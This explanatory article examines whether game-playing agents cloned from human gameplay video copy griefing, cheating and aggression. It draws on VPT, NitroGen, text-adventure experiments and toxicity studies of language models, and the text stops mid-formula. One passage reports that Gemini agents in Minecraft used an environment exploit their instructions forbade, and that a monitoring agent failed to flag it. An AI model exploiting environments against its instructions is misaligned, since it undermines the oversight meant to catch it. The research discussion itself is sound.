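# Do game-playing agents trained on human gameplay video copy griefing, cheating and aggression?

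## How agents learn to play from recordings of people

A game-playing agent is a program that watches a video game and works its controls. One way to build such an agent is to collect many recordings of people playing and train a neural network to imitate the players. OpenAI tried this on a large scale in 2022 with Minecraft, a game of digging up blocks and building with them, and other laboratories have since applied the method to more than a thousand games. Its main attraction is that players have put vast amounts of footage online, which costs very little to download.

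Some players in gameplay footage destroy what strangers have built, lose matches on purpose, exploit bugs or use forbidden software. An agent trained on recordings of them might learn this conduct along with their skills. No published experiment appears to have directly measured how often this happens, so this section starts with how agents are trained and what behavior that training encourages.

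### Behavioural cloning

The basic technique is behavioural cloning, which means training a model to predict the action a recorded player took, given what was on the screen. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on a small cloned agent for the shooter Quake, gives ALVINN, a 1980s neural network for steering a vehicle, as an early example.

Training goes through the recordings moment by moment. At moment t the model, written π, receives the frames so far, o₁ to oₜ, and assigns a probability to every action the player could take next. The training program then looks up what the player really did, aₜ, and adjusts the model's internal weights θ so as to shrink a penalty summed over all moments:

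minimise over θ: Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The penalty for that moment is about 0.1 if the model gave the player's actual action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01.

Suppose the recordings contain 100 near-identical moments in which a player stands beside a neighbour's house, holding an axe. In 97 of them the player walks on, and in 3 the player starts chopping. A model that gives chopping a probability of 3 per cent gets a total penalty of about 13.5 over the 100 moments. A model that gives it 0.1 per cent gets about 20.8, because its penalty for each of the three choppings is nearly 7. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the players' frequencies, and the formula has no term for whether an action was skilful, kind or fair.

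To play, the agent draws an action from its own probabilities, the game produces the next frame, and the cycle repeats. Small errors carry the agent into situations that no recorded player was ever in, where it makes more errors, a problem researchers call compounding error. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's Minecraft agent, reports that the most common thing people do in Minecraft is nothing. They press no key and don't move the mouse 35 per cent of the time. Early versions of the cloned agent often did nothing more than 95 per cent of the time, and the team had to remove idle frames from the data. Plausibly the agent got stuck in a loop, since a history of standing still mostly predicts more standing still. The habit was far more common in the agent than in the data, so how often people do something in the recordings doesn't reliably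 show how often the agent will do it.

The same team ran into a subtler distortion, in which a model that predicts each key separately combines actions that no player combined. Suppose half the players in some situation move forward and attack, while the other half step left and drop what they are holding. The model gives each of the four key presses a probability of one half, so it will sometimes step left and attack. The team fixed this by having the model predict combinations of keys, of which 8,461 remained after the team ruled out pairs that cancel each other.

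A base agent is an agent that has had only this kind of training, on a large and mixed body of gameplay. Most systems people use get further training.

### Video PreTraining

Cloning needs each frame paired with the action the player took, but an ordinary gameplay video holds only the frames. It shows the character turning left but not the mouse movement that caused the turn. Online platforms hold large sets of chess, Go and StarCraft games with the moves attached, but most games have no such logs. Baker and colleagues estimated that recording paid players on the scale of web video would have cost millions of dollars. They developed Video PreTraining (VPT) to work around the shortage of recorded actions.

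The researchers still began by hiring a few players. They advertised on the freelancing site Upwork, offering $20 an hour to play Minecraft's survival mode, in which a player starts with nothing and must gather or craft everything. The contractors used a modified copy of the game that recorded the screen along with every key press and mouse movement. At first, their only instruction was to play as they normally would.

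The team trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The model infers which keys or buttons a player pressed from the frames before and after, and access to the later frames makes this far easier than cloning. If the inventory screen opens in the next frame, the model can infer that the player has just pressed E, whereas a cloning model has to predict that key press from the earlier frames alone. On recordings held back from training, the inverse dynamics model correctly identified 90.6 per cent of key presses and accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movement. It needed roughly a hundredth of the data that a cloning model would. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractor play, about $2,000 worth, would have been nearly as useful.

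The team then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Filtering for survival mode and an uncluttered picture left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled each frame of this footage with a predicted action. The team used the paired frames and actions to train a network of half a billion parameters by ordinary behavioural cloning, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

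The resulting base agent played with a keyboard and mouse at 20 actions a second. It felled trees, turned logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table, the workbench needed to progress through most of the game. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also swam, hunted animals, killed zombies at night, took the contents of village chests, and climbed by jumping and placing a block beneath itself. The agent picked up these behaviors from people in the videos, without anyone setting them as goals.

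The agent then went through two kinds of further training. One was more cloning on a narrower set of recordings, about 420 hours of contractors building a simple house. Afterwards the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and produced its first stone tools. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the game itself and a program scores the results. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with points for each item along the way. A network that started from random weights made almost no progress in about 1.3 million attempts, which is unsurprising because collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. Another agent started from cloning, first on the whole collection and then on video of the opening minutes of a game. After reinforcement learning, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5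 per cent. Human players with the same goal made a diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent.

In that last stage, reinforcement learning tended to overwrite skills that had not yet earned a reward. While the agent mastered logs and planks, it would lose what it had learned about furnaces. So the team added a second penalty, for drifting away from the action probabilities of the original cloned model. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. The penalty applies to all of the agent's behavior, so it preserves an unused skill like smelting iron and would equally preserve an unused habit of smashing things, except where the rewards favor a change.

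### NitroGen

VPT covered one game, while *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, January 2026), from NVIDIA and several universities, covered more than 1,000. It did this by using videos that already show the players' actions. Some players run software that draws a small gamepad in a corner of the screen and lights up each button as they press it. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of this footage, in 38,739 videos from 818 people.

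Reading the actions took some work because the drawn gamepads vary in make, size and transparency. For each video, a program compared 25 sampled frames with about 300 known controller pictures to locate the gamepad. A second network then used the cropped gamepad from two consecutive frames at a time to identify which buttons were pressed and where each joystick pointed on an 11-by-11 grid. The team trained this network on 8 million frames made by pasting controller pictures with random button presses onto game frames, so the right answers were known. On real recordings, it read the buttons correctly in 96 per cent of frames. Filtering out idle stretches left 40,000 hours of video. Finally, the team blanked out the drawn gamepad in every video so that the agent couldn't learn to copy the actions from it.

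*Cortex* distinguishes NitroGen's method from an inverse dynamics model like VPT's, which infers a key press from its consequences. NitroGen instead reads a display of the press. The display lags slightly, and because players remap their buttons, the same press can mean a jump in one video and a dodge in another.

The training is still cloning, but it uses a method called flow matching. A real run of 16 consecutive actions, a, is blended with random noise, ε, to give (1 − t)ε + ta, where t is between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend and the current frame, and is trained to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to what the player did, by minimising the squared error. When the agent plays, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in 16 small steps to reach a set of actions. Different noise gives different actions, so here too the agent samples from the range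 of things players did rather than averaging them.

NitroGen works from a single frame at a time, and giving it earlier frames brought no benefit. It therefore reacts quickly but cannot plan far ahead, and it does not take instructions. It is mainly useful as a starting point for further training. When the researchers trained it further on a game it had never seen, it completed up to 52 per cent more tasks than an identical network trained from scratch on the same data.

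Magne and colleagues note that gamepad displays began mostly among speedrunners, people who try to finish a game as fast as possible, often by exploiting its bugs. Casual players now use them too, but an agent trained on videos with these displays has probably seen more glitches than one trained on "minecraft survival for beginners" videos.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

Pixel-to-keyboard agents can now complete much longer tasks than the crafting that VPT learned. *Lumine* (2025) described an agent that could finish an hour-long mission in the role-playing game Genshin Impact about as efficiently as an expert. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, reports that its successor was trained on over 10,000 hours of gameplay across 134 games. It finishes the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, then completes an expansion to that game which was absent from its training. TechNode's *MiHoYo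 team open-sources GameScaling models that control games* (2026) covered an open family of keyboard-and-mouse models from the Chinese studio miHoYo in October. A month later, Sada (2026), in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*, described another miHoYo model, called Gamer, which works from five screenshots a second. Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, reports that investors put $220 million into General Intuition, which trains models on game data, in September at a valuation of $6.2 billion.

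Developers now get action labels in several ways. P2P, another agent for many games, has a public collection of over 8,300 hours of play with the players' inputs recorded directly. VPT's method also remains in use. *MOBA-VL* (2026) trained an inverse dynamics model on recorded play of Honor of Kings and used it to label about 24 hours of livestreams. That is a tiny amount, but Honor of Kings is a team game among strangers, where players can let their teammates down, whereas VPT's searches favoured videos of people playing alone.

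The most publicised Minecraft result of the autumn used a different method. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google DeepMind's general-purpose coding agent in a fresh world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents wrote short JavaScript programs, ran them through a library called Mineflayer and read the text that came back before writing the next one, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. They killed the dragon on Easy difficulty after 2,783 programs, 605 deaths and 27 hours 14 minutes. Their knowledge of Minecraft came from Gemini's general training data, so any bad behaviour would not have come from cloned key presses.

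Faldor and colleagues wrote in October that playing from pixels "remains much harder" than this. By December, Zou was reporting that low-level control was no longer the main bottleneck and that the remaining failures had more to do with memory and learning during play.

The Gemini run also shows that fair play can be hard to define. Through Mineflayer, the agents could see which blocks lay behind solid rock, information that would get a human player banned on many public servers. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void so that the empty region would unload and the dragon would reset. Their instructions forbade exploiting flaws in the environment, but a fifth agent assigned to watch for such exploits flagged nothing. Human players also use this shortcut, and nobody minded it in that setting.

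### Griefing, exploits, cheating and aggression

Misconduct is a useful umbrella word for four sorts of behaviour.

Griefing means playing to spoil the game for others. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, give a typical case from League of Legends, in which two teams, usually of five, try to destroy each other's base. After 20 minutes a losing team may vote to surrender, but surrendering takes at least four votes. If the vote fails, some of the players who voted to surrender take revenge on their own team by "intentional feeding", walking up to the enemy and letting themselves die.

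An exploit uses ordinary inputs to take advantage of a bug or unintended game mechanic. In Super Mario 64, a player can repeatedly jump backwards up a staircase to build up enough speed to get past a barrier meant to stop anyone with fewer than 70 stars. Speedrunners admire this trick, and it harms nobody. An exploit becomes abusive when, for example, a player uses it to duplicate valuables in a world shared with other people.

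Cheating is gaining an advantage by breaking the rules, typically with outside software. It was common enough in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive that the game's makers set up a system for experienced players to review suspected cheaters. One common tool in the game shows opponents through walls. An agent that can only press keys and move the mouse cannot install such a tool. At most, it can copy the movements of someone who used one, such as aiming at a blank wall just before an enemy steps out from behind it.

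Aggression is harder to define because most popular games allow a lot of violence. It counts as misconduct when it goes beyond what the game or its players accept, for example killing another player on a Minecraft server whose members have agreed to build in peace. In VPT's list of actions, the left mouse button is called "attack". Players press it to chop a tree, fight a zombie or hit another player, and only the picture on the screen shows which one they are doing.

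Blackburn and Kwak cite Foo and Koivisto's division of griefing into harassment, power imposition, scamming and greed play. Harassment is tormenting someone, for instance by following them and blocking their way. Power imposition is showing off dominance, as when a veteran repeatedly kills the same beginner. Scamming is tricking people out of their goods, often in a trade. Greed play is taking what others have earned, such as the treasure from a monster they fought. Foo and Koivisto set it apart because the greedy player usually wants to win, and the annoyance is a by-product. Imitating these kinds of griefing takes very different abilities. An agent that reacts to a single frame could hit whoever is standing in front of it, but it could hardly carry out a scam.

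Customs differ from game to game, and players disagree about what counts as bad behavior. Even where they agree, much of the definition depends on intent, and a recording contains only frames and key presses. Blackburn and Kwak point out that someone who seems to be rushing in to die on purpose may just be bad at the game. Recordings of a spiteful player and a beginner look nearly the same, and the cloning loss does not distinguish between them.

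## The view that agents will copy misconduct as language models copied toxic text

Two of the teams that built cloned agents have warned that such agents may behave as badly as some of the people they imitate. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave the more direct warning in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. Their agent learned from 9,875 hours of unfiltered play of Bleeding Edge, an online combat game for two teams of four. They write that an agent of this kind "will inevitably learn to imitate all behaviors found within the human gameplay", including those of beginners and malicious players. They compare this to the toxic replies of a language model that has had no corrective training.

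Baker and colleagues gave a milder warning. They expected no direct harm from their own Minecraft agent. But they wrote that, as the method improves and spreads to other fields, developers will need to look out for harms already known from models trained on internet data, "such as emulating inappropriate behavior". They supported that phrase with a citation to a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others.

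So both teams reason from what happened with text. The comparison has some mathematical basis, because language models and cloned agents learn by minimising the same kind of loss.

### What the cloning loss rewards

Take any situation h, meaning everything the model has received up to some moment. Write p(a | h) for the share of recorded players who take action a in that situation, and π(a | h) for the probability the model gives it. Averaged over many recordings, the cloning penalty is

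−Σₐ p(a | h) log π(a | h) = H(p) + D(p ‖ π)

The first term on the right, H(p) = −Σₐ p log p, is the entropy of the players' choices, which measures how unpredictable those choices are. The second, D(p ‖ π) = Σₐ p log(p/π), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the players' frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match for every action. Training cannot change the entropy, which depends only on the players, so it can lower the penalty only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the players' frequencies.

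In the earlier example, a player stands with an axe beside a neighbour's house in 100 moments and starts chopping in 3 of them. A model that gave chopping a probability of 0.1 per cent had a total penalty of 20.8. Of that, 13.5 is entropy, which no model could avoid, and the other 7.3 comes from giving chopping a lower probability than the players' actual rate of 3 per cent.

Now suppose that a share g(h) of the players in situation h are griefing. Then

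p(a | h) = (1 − g(h)) · p_decent(a | h) + g(h) · p_grief(a | h)

and the model with the lowest penalty reproduces the whole mixture. Nothing in the formula marks the second part as unwanted. The order of p and π inside the divergence also matters. If players sometimes do a thing and the model gives it almost no chance, the ratio p/π becomes very large, and if the model gives it no chance at all, the penalty is infinite. Cloning therefore pushes a model to cover everything that players do, including the rare things, rather than settle on what most of them do.

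The share g(h) changes as the recording goes on. Suppose that 2 per cent of the players on a server are griefers, and that griefers carry explosives up to other people's doors 50 times as often as everyone else. At first, the odds that a given player is a griefer are 2 to 98. Once the player arrives at someone else's door with explosives, the odds are 100 to 98, slightly better than even. A good clone would then give about equal weight to what griefers do and what other players do when predicting the next few seconds. It could learn this from which events tend to follow which, without any concept of griefing. When the agent is playing, its own recent actions are part of h, so if it happens to sample one bad act, another can become more likely.

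This argument applies to a network that reaches the lowest possible penalty, and real networks stop short of that. A rare behaviour contributes little to the total penalty, so a model can fail to learn it and still do well. Baker and colleagues thought offensive building was too rare in their videos for the agent to reproduce. There is some evidence that agents copy common behaviour proportionally. When the Bleeding Edge agent managed to leave the starting area, it used the three exits in roughly the same proportions as the players. But the choice of exit is morally neutral, and all three options were common.

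### Toxic text as a precedent

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with the same penalty. The Bleeding Edge agent is even more similar, because its network has the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers have measured copying from training data in far more detail for GPT-2 and its successors than for game-playing agents.

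Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave the first halves to five language models as prompts. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each. Gehman and colleagues scored the text with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, and counted any score above 0.5 as toxic. Because toxic sentences are fairly rare online, they drew 25,000 of the original sentences from each quarter of the scale.

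GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88 per cent of the toxic prompts and 48 per cent of the harmless ones. With no prompt, it had a 33 per cent chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. At every step, the sampling method discards the least likely words, which together hold roughly a tenth of the probability, so extremely unlikely word choices don't explain these results.

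The team then looked for the source in GPT-2's training text and found that about 4.3 per cent of the documents scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded pages from a list of offensive Reddit forums. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 of the training documents on forums that the site banned or quarantined. GPT-1, an earlier model trained on books, turned toxic on 60 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-2, and its books contained more toxic text than GPT-2's documents. GPT-2's figure fell to 23 per cent after the researchers trained it further on non-toxic documents, and rose to 77 per cent after further training on toxic ones.

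The 48 per cent is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries, and is easily misread. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 write a single continuation for each prompt and found that 4.2 per cent of those following harmless prompts were toxic. This figure is probably close to the 4.3 per cent of training documents that were toxic partly by luck, so the match does not confirm the divergence argument as precisely as it seems to. One figure counts whole documents and the other counts snippets of 20 tokens, and the prompts were not a random sample of GPT-2's training text.

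Taken together, the two studies suggest that toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts. If every continuation had an independent 4.2 per cent chance of being toxic, about 66 per cent of harmless prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, but the measured figure was 48 per cent. Gehman and colleagues noticed that the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A model with a low average rate of toxicity can therefore still misbehave often in certain situations.

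For a cleaner test of cause and effect, a researcher has to train models from scratch and vary the dose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did this with a language model of about a billion parameters. They kept a fixed amount of cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They trained each version twice. With 10 per cent of 4chan in the mix, toxicity on a sample of Gehman and colleagues' prompts rose from 31 to 46 on a scale of 100. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, it rose from 41 to 50. (The same model was easier to correct afterwards, which is where the paper gets its title.)

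Training on more 4chan posts produced a more toxic model, but toxicity did not rise in proportion, and a developer could not have worked it out from the share of 4chan posts alone. The model trained on no 4chan posts still scored 31, partly because many of the prompts were toxic and perhaps partly because the cleaned text contained some toxic material.

Intervening on an existing model has had a similar result. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite a collection of hate speech to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the meaning as possible, then trained GPT2-XL further on the rewritten text. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42 to 18 per cent. Toxicity also fell in three larger models.

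Base models newer than GPT-2 still show the pattern. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared seven open models. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity probability of 20 per cent on harmless prompts and 99 per cent on toxic ones. In the version Meta trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 2.6 and 63 per cent. For Mistral 7B, they fell from 22 to 4.7 per cent on harmless prompts and from 99.5 to 79 per cent on toxic ones. The paper describes this measure as an average toxicity score, but several values are higher than the maximum scores printed beside them, so it is more likely the share of prompts that led to toxic text. These models are small and more than two years old. Most people now use models that have had much more corrective training, and seldom see what a base model writes.

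Some researchers have responded by changing the training. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a method for models that moderate online discussion, which need to recognise toxic sentences without learning to write them. Ordinary next-token training does not separate these two skills. Ordinary behavioural cloning doesn't either, because an agent that learns to predict a griefer's next action also learns to perform it.

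### Evidence from text adventures

The closest evidence from games comes from text adventures such as Zork, where the player reads a description of a place and types commands like "open window". CALM, a system that Yao and colleagues published in 2020, plays these games in two stages. A GPT-2 model trained on transcripts of people playing more than 500 text games first proposes commands that would make sense at that point. A second network, which learns by reinforcement from the game's score, then picks one. Human habits therefore determine which commands the agent considers, and it chooses among them based on what it has learned from the score.

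In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested CALM and several related agents, including their own, GALAD, on Jiminy Cricket, 25 text adventures in which other researchers had labelled actions as harmful or beneficial. The paper concludes that the data used to train the command generators "contain a bias that skews agents towards harmful behaviors". It supports this with a figure of 31.4 per cent, which comes from comparing the agents. The first agent, NAIL, follows hand-written rules and has no human transcripts to imitate.

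| Agent | What the command generator learned from | Separate moral check during play | Harm score | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIL | Nothing (hand-written rules) | No | 2.74 | 0.89 |
| CALM | Human transcripts | No | 2.35 | 3.48 |
| CMPS | Human transcripts | Yes | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| CMPS+ | Human transcripts and perfect play by programs | Yes | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| GALAD | As CMPS+, with less weight on harmful commands | No | 1.26 | 3.76 |
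| GALAD− | As CMPS+, with the weighting reversed | No | 2.20 | 3.49 |

The 31.4 per cent figure compares CMPS+ with CMPS. Both agents learned from the human transcripts and had the moral check, but CMPS+ also learned from programs that play 31 games perfectly. The comparison therefore doesn't measure what human players contributed. Ammanabrolu and colleagues write that CMPS+ acts harmfully 31.4 per cent more than CMPS, but they seem to have divided the difference between the two scores by the larger one. Measured from CMPS, the increase is about 46 per cent.

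One plausible reason for the increase is that winning a text adventure often requires theft. In Zork, the player breaks into a house and takes what is inside, and the game awards points along the way. CMPS+ also gets slightly further into the games, which gives it more chances to do harm. This extra progress cannot fully explain the increase, because harm per unit of progress also rose, from 0.44 to 0.60.

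CALM's own score also does not show that people taught it to misbehave. NAIL, which imitated no one, did more harm on average while getting about a quarter as far, though CALM did more harm in 10 of the 25 games, including the first Zork. An agent can break and steal things by trying whatever commands the game accepts, so a high harm score alone is not a sign of copying.

The comparison between GALAD and GALAD− is better evidence, though the paper makes less of it in this connection. For each command in the transcripts, a language model trained on people's moral judgments estimated the probability that the command was bad in its context. The team multiplied the usual penalty by one minus that probability:

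loss = λ · (1 − P(bad | context, command)) · (−log P(command | context))

where λ is a constant. A command that was almost certainly bad thus contributed almost nothing to training, and the generator had little reason to learn it. For GALAD− the team reversed the weighting, to favour the commands that the moral model disapproved of. Both agents had the same transcripts and the same kind of reinforcement learning afterwards, yet GALAD− did about 75 per cent more harm. The conduct that the generator imitated made its way into the finished agent, even though a second network was choosing commands purely for points. It also carried over to new games, because the team had made sure that none of the 25 test games appeared in the transcripts.

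This still differs somewhat from griefing, because the victims are characters in a story where crime is often part of the plot. The labels also ignore context, so breaking into a house counts as bad whatever the reason. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it, the workers agreed with the label of good or bad 67 per cent of the time. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with a multiplayer game, by training an agent to imitate a group of players with a known share of griefers and counting how often the agent griefs.

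### Whether a key press is like an insult

One objection to the comparison with text is that the harm done by a game input depends on the situation. Pressing the left mouse button is harmful only if the player is facing, say, a teammate or somebody else's wall. An insult is harmful as soon as someone reads it, and a classifier can detect it from the words.

It is largely true that toxicity in text is easier to detect than misconduct in gameplay, although the difference is smaller than it looks. Surana and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks the word "kill" also blocks a discussion of killing cancer cells. Ratings from Perspective, a toxicity classifier, matched Gehman and colleagues' own judgments on 80 per cent of a sample of GPT-2's writing. Hostile text can also be polite. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, a method that steers a model away from words a deliberately toxic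 model would be likely to produce. All the continuations of ordinary prompts were classified as safe, compared with 98.5 per cent for prompts from ToxiGen, which express prejudice without slurs or swearing. The second figure may be too high, since toxicity classifiers are known to be weaker on veiled hostility. Still, a person can usually judge a paragraph from the text alone, whereas judging a Minecraft clip may also require finding out who built the house and what the players on that server had agreed.

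The objection is much weaker as a point about learning, because cloning does not require anyone to recognise misconduct. If players usually hit zombies and occasionally hit teammates, a model minimises its penalty by doing the same. The click is harmful because of its context, and the model conditions on that context.

Experience with text suggests that context strongly affects a base model's output. Llama's jump from 20 to 99 per cent came only from changing the prompt. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting Wikipedia's web address in front of the text had the opposite effect, making an ordinary model's output less toxic. The effect was larger in a model that had seen web addresses alongside its text for most of its training.

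Models may even follow context more closely than people do. In Gehman and colleagues' sentences, a toxic first half was very slightly less likely to be followed by a toxic second half (a correlation of −0.08). This is partly due to how they selected the sentences, but it does mean that the toxicity was usually confined to one half. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely tracked that of the prompt, and cited this as a sign that such models can be too strongly influenced by the prompt. An agent with the same tendency might continue a bout of griefing longer than a human griefer would.

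However, a short memory can lead an agent to do harm that was rare in the footage, because the agent lacks context that the players had. The Bleeding Edge agent works from the last 32 frames, or about three seconds of play, and NitroGen works from one. A house's owner may have become clear ten minutes earlier. Suppose players facing a house knock out a block 20 per cent of the time if the house is their own, because they are rebuilding, and 1 per cent of the time if it is someone else's. Suppose also that nine in ten such moments in the recordings involve the player's own house, and that the frames look the same in both cases. The best prediction from those frames is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1, or about 18 per cent. The agent would then damage strangers' houses about 18 times as often as the players did, having learned to do so almost entirely from people rebuilding their own.

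The analogy is weaker for misconduct that takes a long time to carry out. A slur is one or two tokens long, whereas making a crafting table takes a skilled Minecraft player about 970 consecutive actions. VPT's base agent made them at roughly a thirtieth of the contractors' rate, although the training videos must have been full of examples. Agents would presumably have similar difficulty copying elaborate sabotage. The analogy is strongest for simple misconduct, such as hitting a teammate, which takes one click, or walking into the enemy to die, which takes little more than holding down a key.

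## The view that little misconduct will carry over

Minecraft players can write words with blocks, so Baker and colleagues considered whether the people they hired to play for VPT might spell out something offensive. They saw nobody try it in the recordings they watched. There were too many web videos to check by eye. They wrote that if people built offensive things in those videos, the agent could learn to do the same, but they expected this to be "rare enough that our model would not be likely to reproduce it".

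They gave no count to support this, and they were writing about one kind of misconduct in one game, but the same reasoning would cover most griefing. Two reasons besides rarity also support the optimistic view. A developer can make an agent favour whatever most players would do, and some misconduct leaves nothing in a recording that an agent could imitate.

### Rarity

A perfect clone would reproduce a rare behaviour at exactly the players' rate, so rarity can push misconduct below that rate only if the network copies imperfectly. Real networks do, and VPT gives several examples. Smaller versions of the agent began making crafting tables only after training on more than 5,000 hours of footage. When reinforcement learning started directly from the base agent, the agent never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think this is probably because the base agent hardly ever smelted iron,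 even with the materials in hand, although it had trained on videos of players using furnaces.

The team also trained a version of the agent on the players' spoken commentary, so that it could respond to sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds". It gathered more seeds, wood or dirt when asked. The researchers couldn't get it to pick flowers or hunt, which players do less often early in the game (hunting is also harder). After watching videos of its play, they weren't convinced that asking for a house brought it any closer to building one. Since the agent is this unreliable at building houses on request, it is very unlikely to spell out a slur in blocks.

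That last point is more about difficulty than rarity, and difficulty protects people less as agents improve. VPT struggled with a crafting table, whereas Lumine 2 finishes a whole role-playing game.

A network gains little from learning a rare habit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the footage shows another player's base, and the player wrecks it in 20 per cent of those scenes. Wrecking then makes up 0.1 per cent of all recorded play. A model that gave wrecking a 1 per cent chance in those scenes, instead of the true 20, would add about 0.43 to its average penalty there, but only about 0.002 to its average over all the footage.

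In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) trained a small network to imitate Minecraft players. Late in training, its penalty averaged about 1.5 and typically fluctuated by about 0.03. A saving of 0.002 is tiny beside that, but not negligible, because the fluctuations average out over millions of examples while the pressure to learn the habit is always in the same direction. Still, a network with limited capacity or training time has other things to learn first that reduce the penalty more.

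Language models show a similar weakness. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that they underestimate the probability of sequences from the language they are modelling, and that the error grows as the sequences get rarer. By analogy, a cloned agent would commit rare acts, such as elaborate sabotage, less often than the players did. The paper also found that the models overestimated the probability of malformed sequences. The equivalent in a game would be clumsy behaviour that no player showed, such as digging aimlessly into somebody's wall.

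A clone can even do things that were absent from its data. After Baker and colleagues removed every idle moment from the footage, a version of VPT that chose each key separately was still often idle, because it could select "not pressed" for every key.

### Favouring what most players do

A developer can also change how the agent picks from the probabilities it has learned. The usual control is called temperature, written τ. It replaces each probability with

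π_τ(a | h) = π(a | h)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b | h)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower values shift probability towards the likelier actions, and near zero the agent always takes the likeliest one. Suppose an agent faces a two-way choice and has a 20 per cent chance of wrecking a base. At a temperature of 0.5 both probabilities are squared and rescaled, giving 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6 per cent. At 0.25 the chance is 0.4 per cent. The agent needs no new training for this, and nobody has to identify the griefers.

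Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that this can make an imitator better than the people it imitates. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on written records of chess games from the website Lichess, without showing them a board or giving them the rules. Each network learned only from players with ratings (a measure of playing strength) up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. To rate the networks, the researchers had them play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. With the temperature at 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

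This works because weak players tend to make different mistakes. Imagine 100 of them in the same position, with 40 finding the good move and the other 60 spread over a dozen bad ones. The good move is the most likely, even though most of the players missed it, so always choosing the most likely move is like taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a perfect imitator at ordinary temperature can't beat the best of its players, because it plays like an average of them. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

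Probably the most hopeful argument for this view is that, if griefing resembles a blunder, an agent at low temperature could behave better than any of the people in its recordings. Most players presumably lapse now and then, but at different moments and in different ways. At low temperature the agent favors the most common action in each situation, so it would leave out these lapses.

This view depends on people's faults being different and on the most likely action being the good one. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found that these players' choices in common positions varied less than those of weaker groups, and think this is why the vote didn't help. Random slips may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

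Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea under tighter control. They simulated experts writing about fictional people and places, with each expert's errors chosen at random. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, a GPT-2 model trained on their writing still got more than 80 per cent right at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. But Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote may not correct. Players also share habits, so if most people on a server loot any unguarded chest, a majority vote will favour looting.

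Lowering the sampling temperature can make misconduct more frequent even when only a minority of players engage in it. Suppose 30 per cent of players smash a certain chest, while the other 70 per cent split evenly among seven harmless actions, such as turning left or opening a menu. Halving the temperature raises the agent's chance of smashing the chest from 30 to 56 per cent. VPT's agent chooses among thousands of key combinations, so harmless behaviour could easily be split in this way. Griefing could be split as well, and it's hard to guess which effect would be larger.

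Another problem is that some situations attract griefers. Abreu and colleagues show that a mixed group can teach a model well if people mostly appear in the data where they are competent, as lawyers mostly comment on questions of law. For two experts, a and b, the following average over situations has to be positive:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

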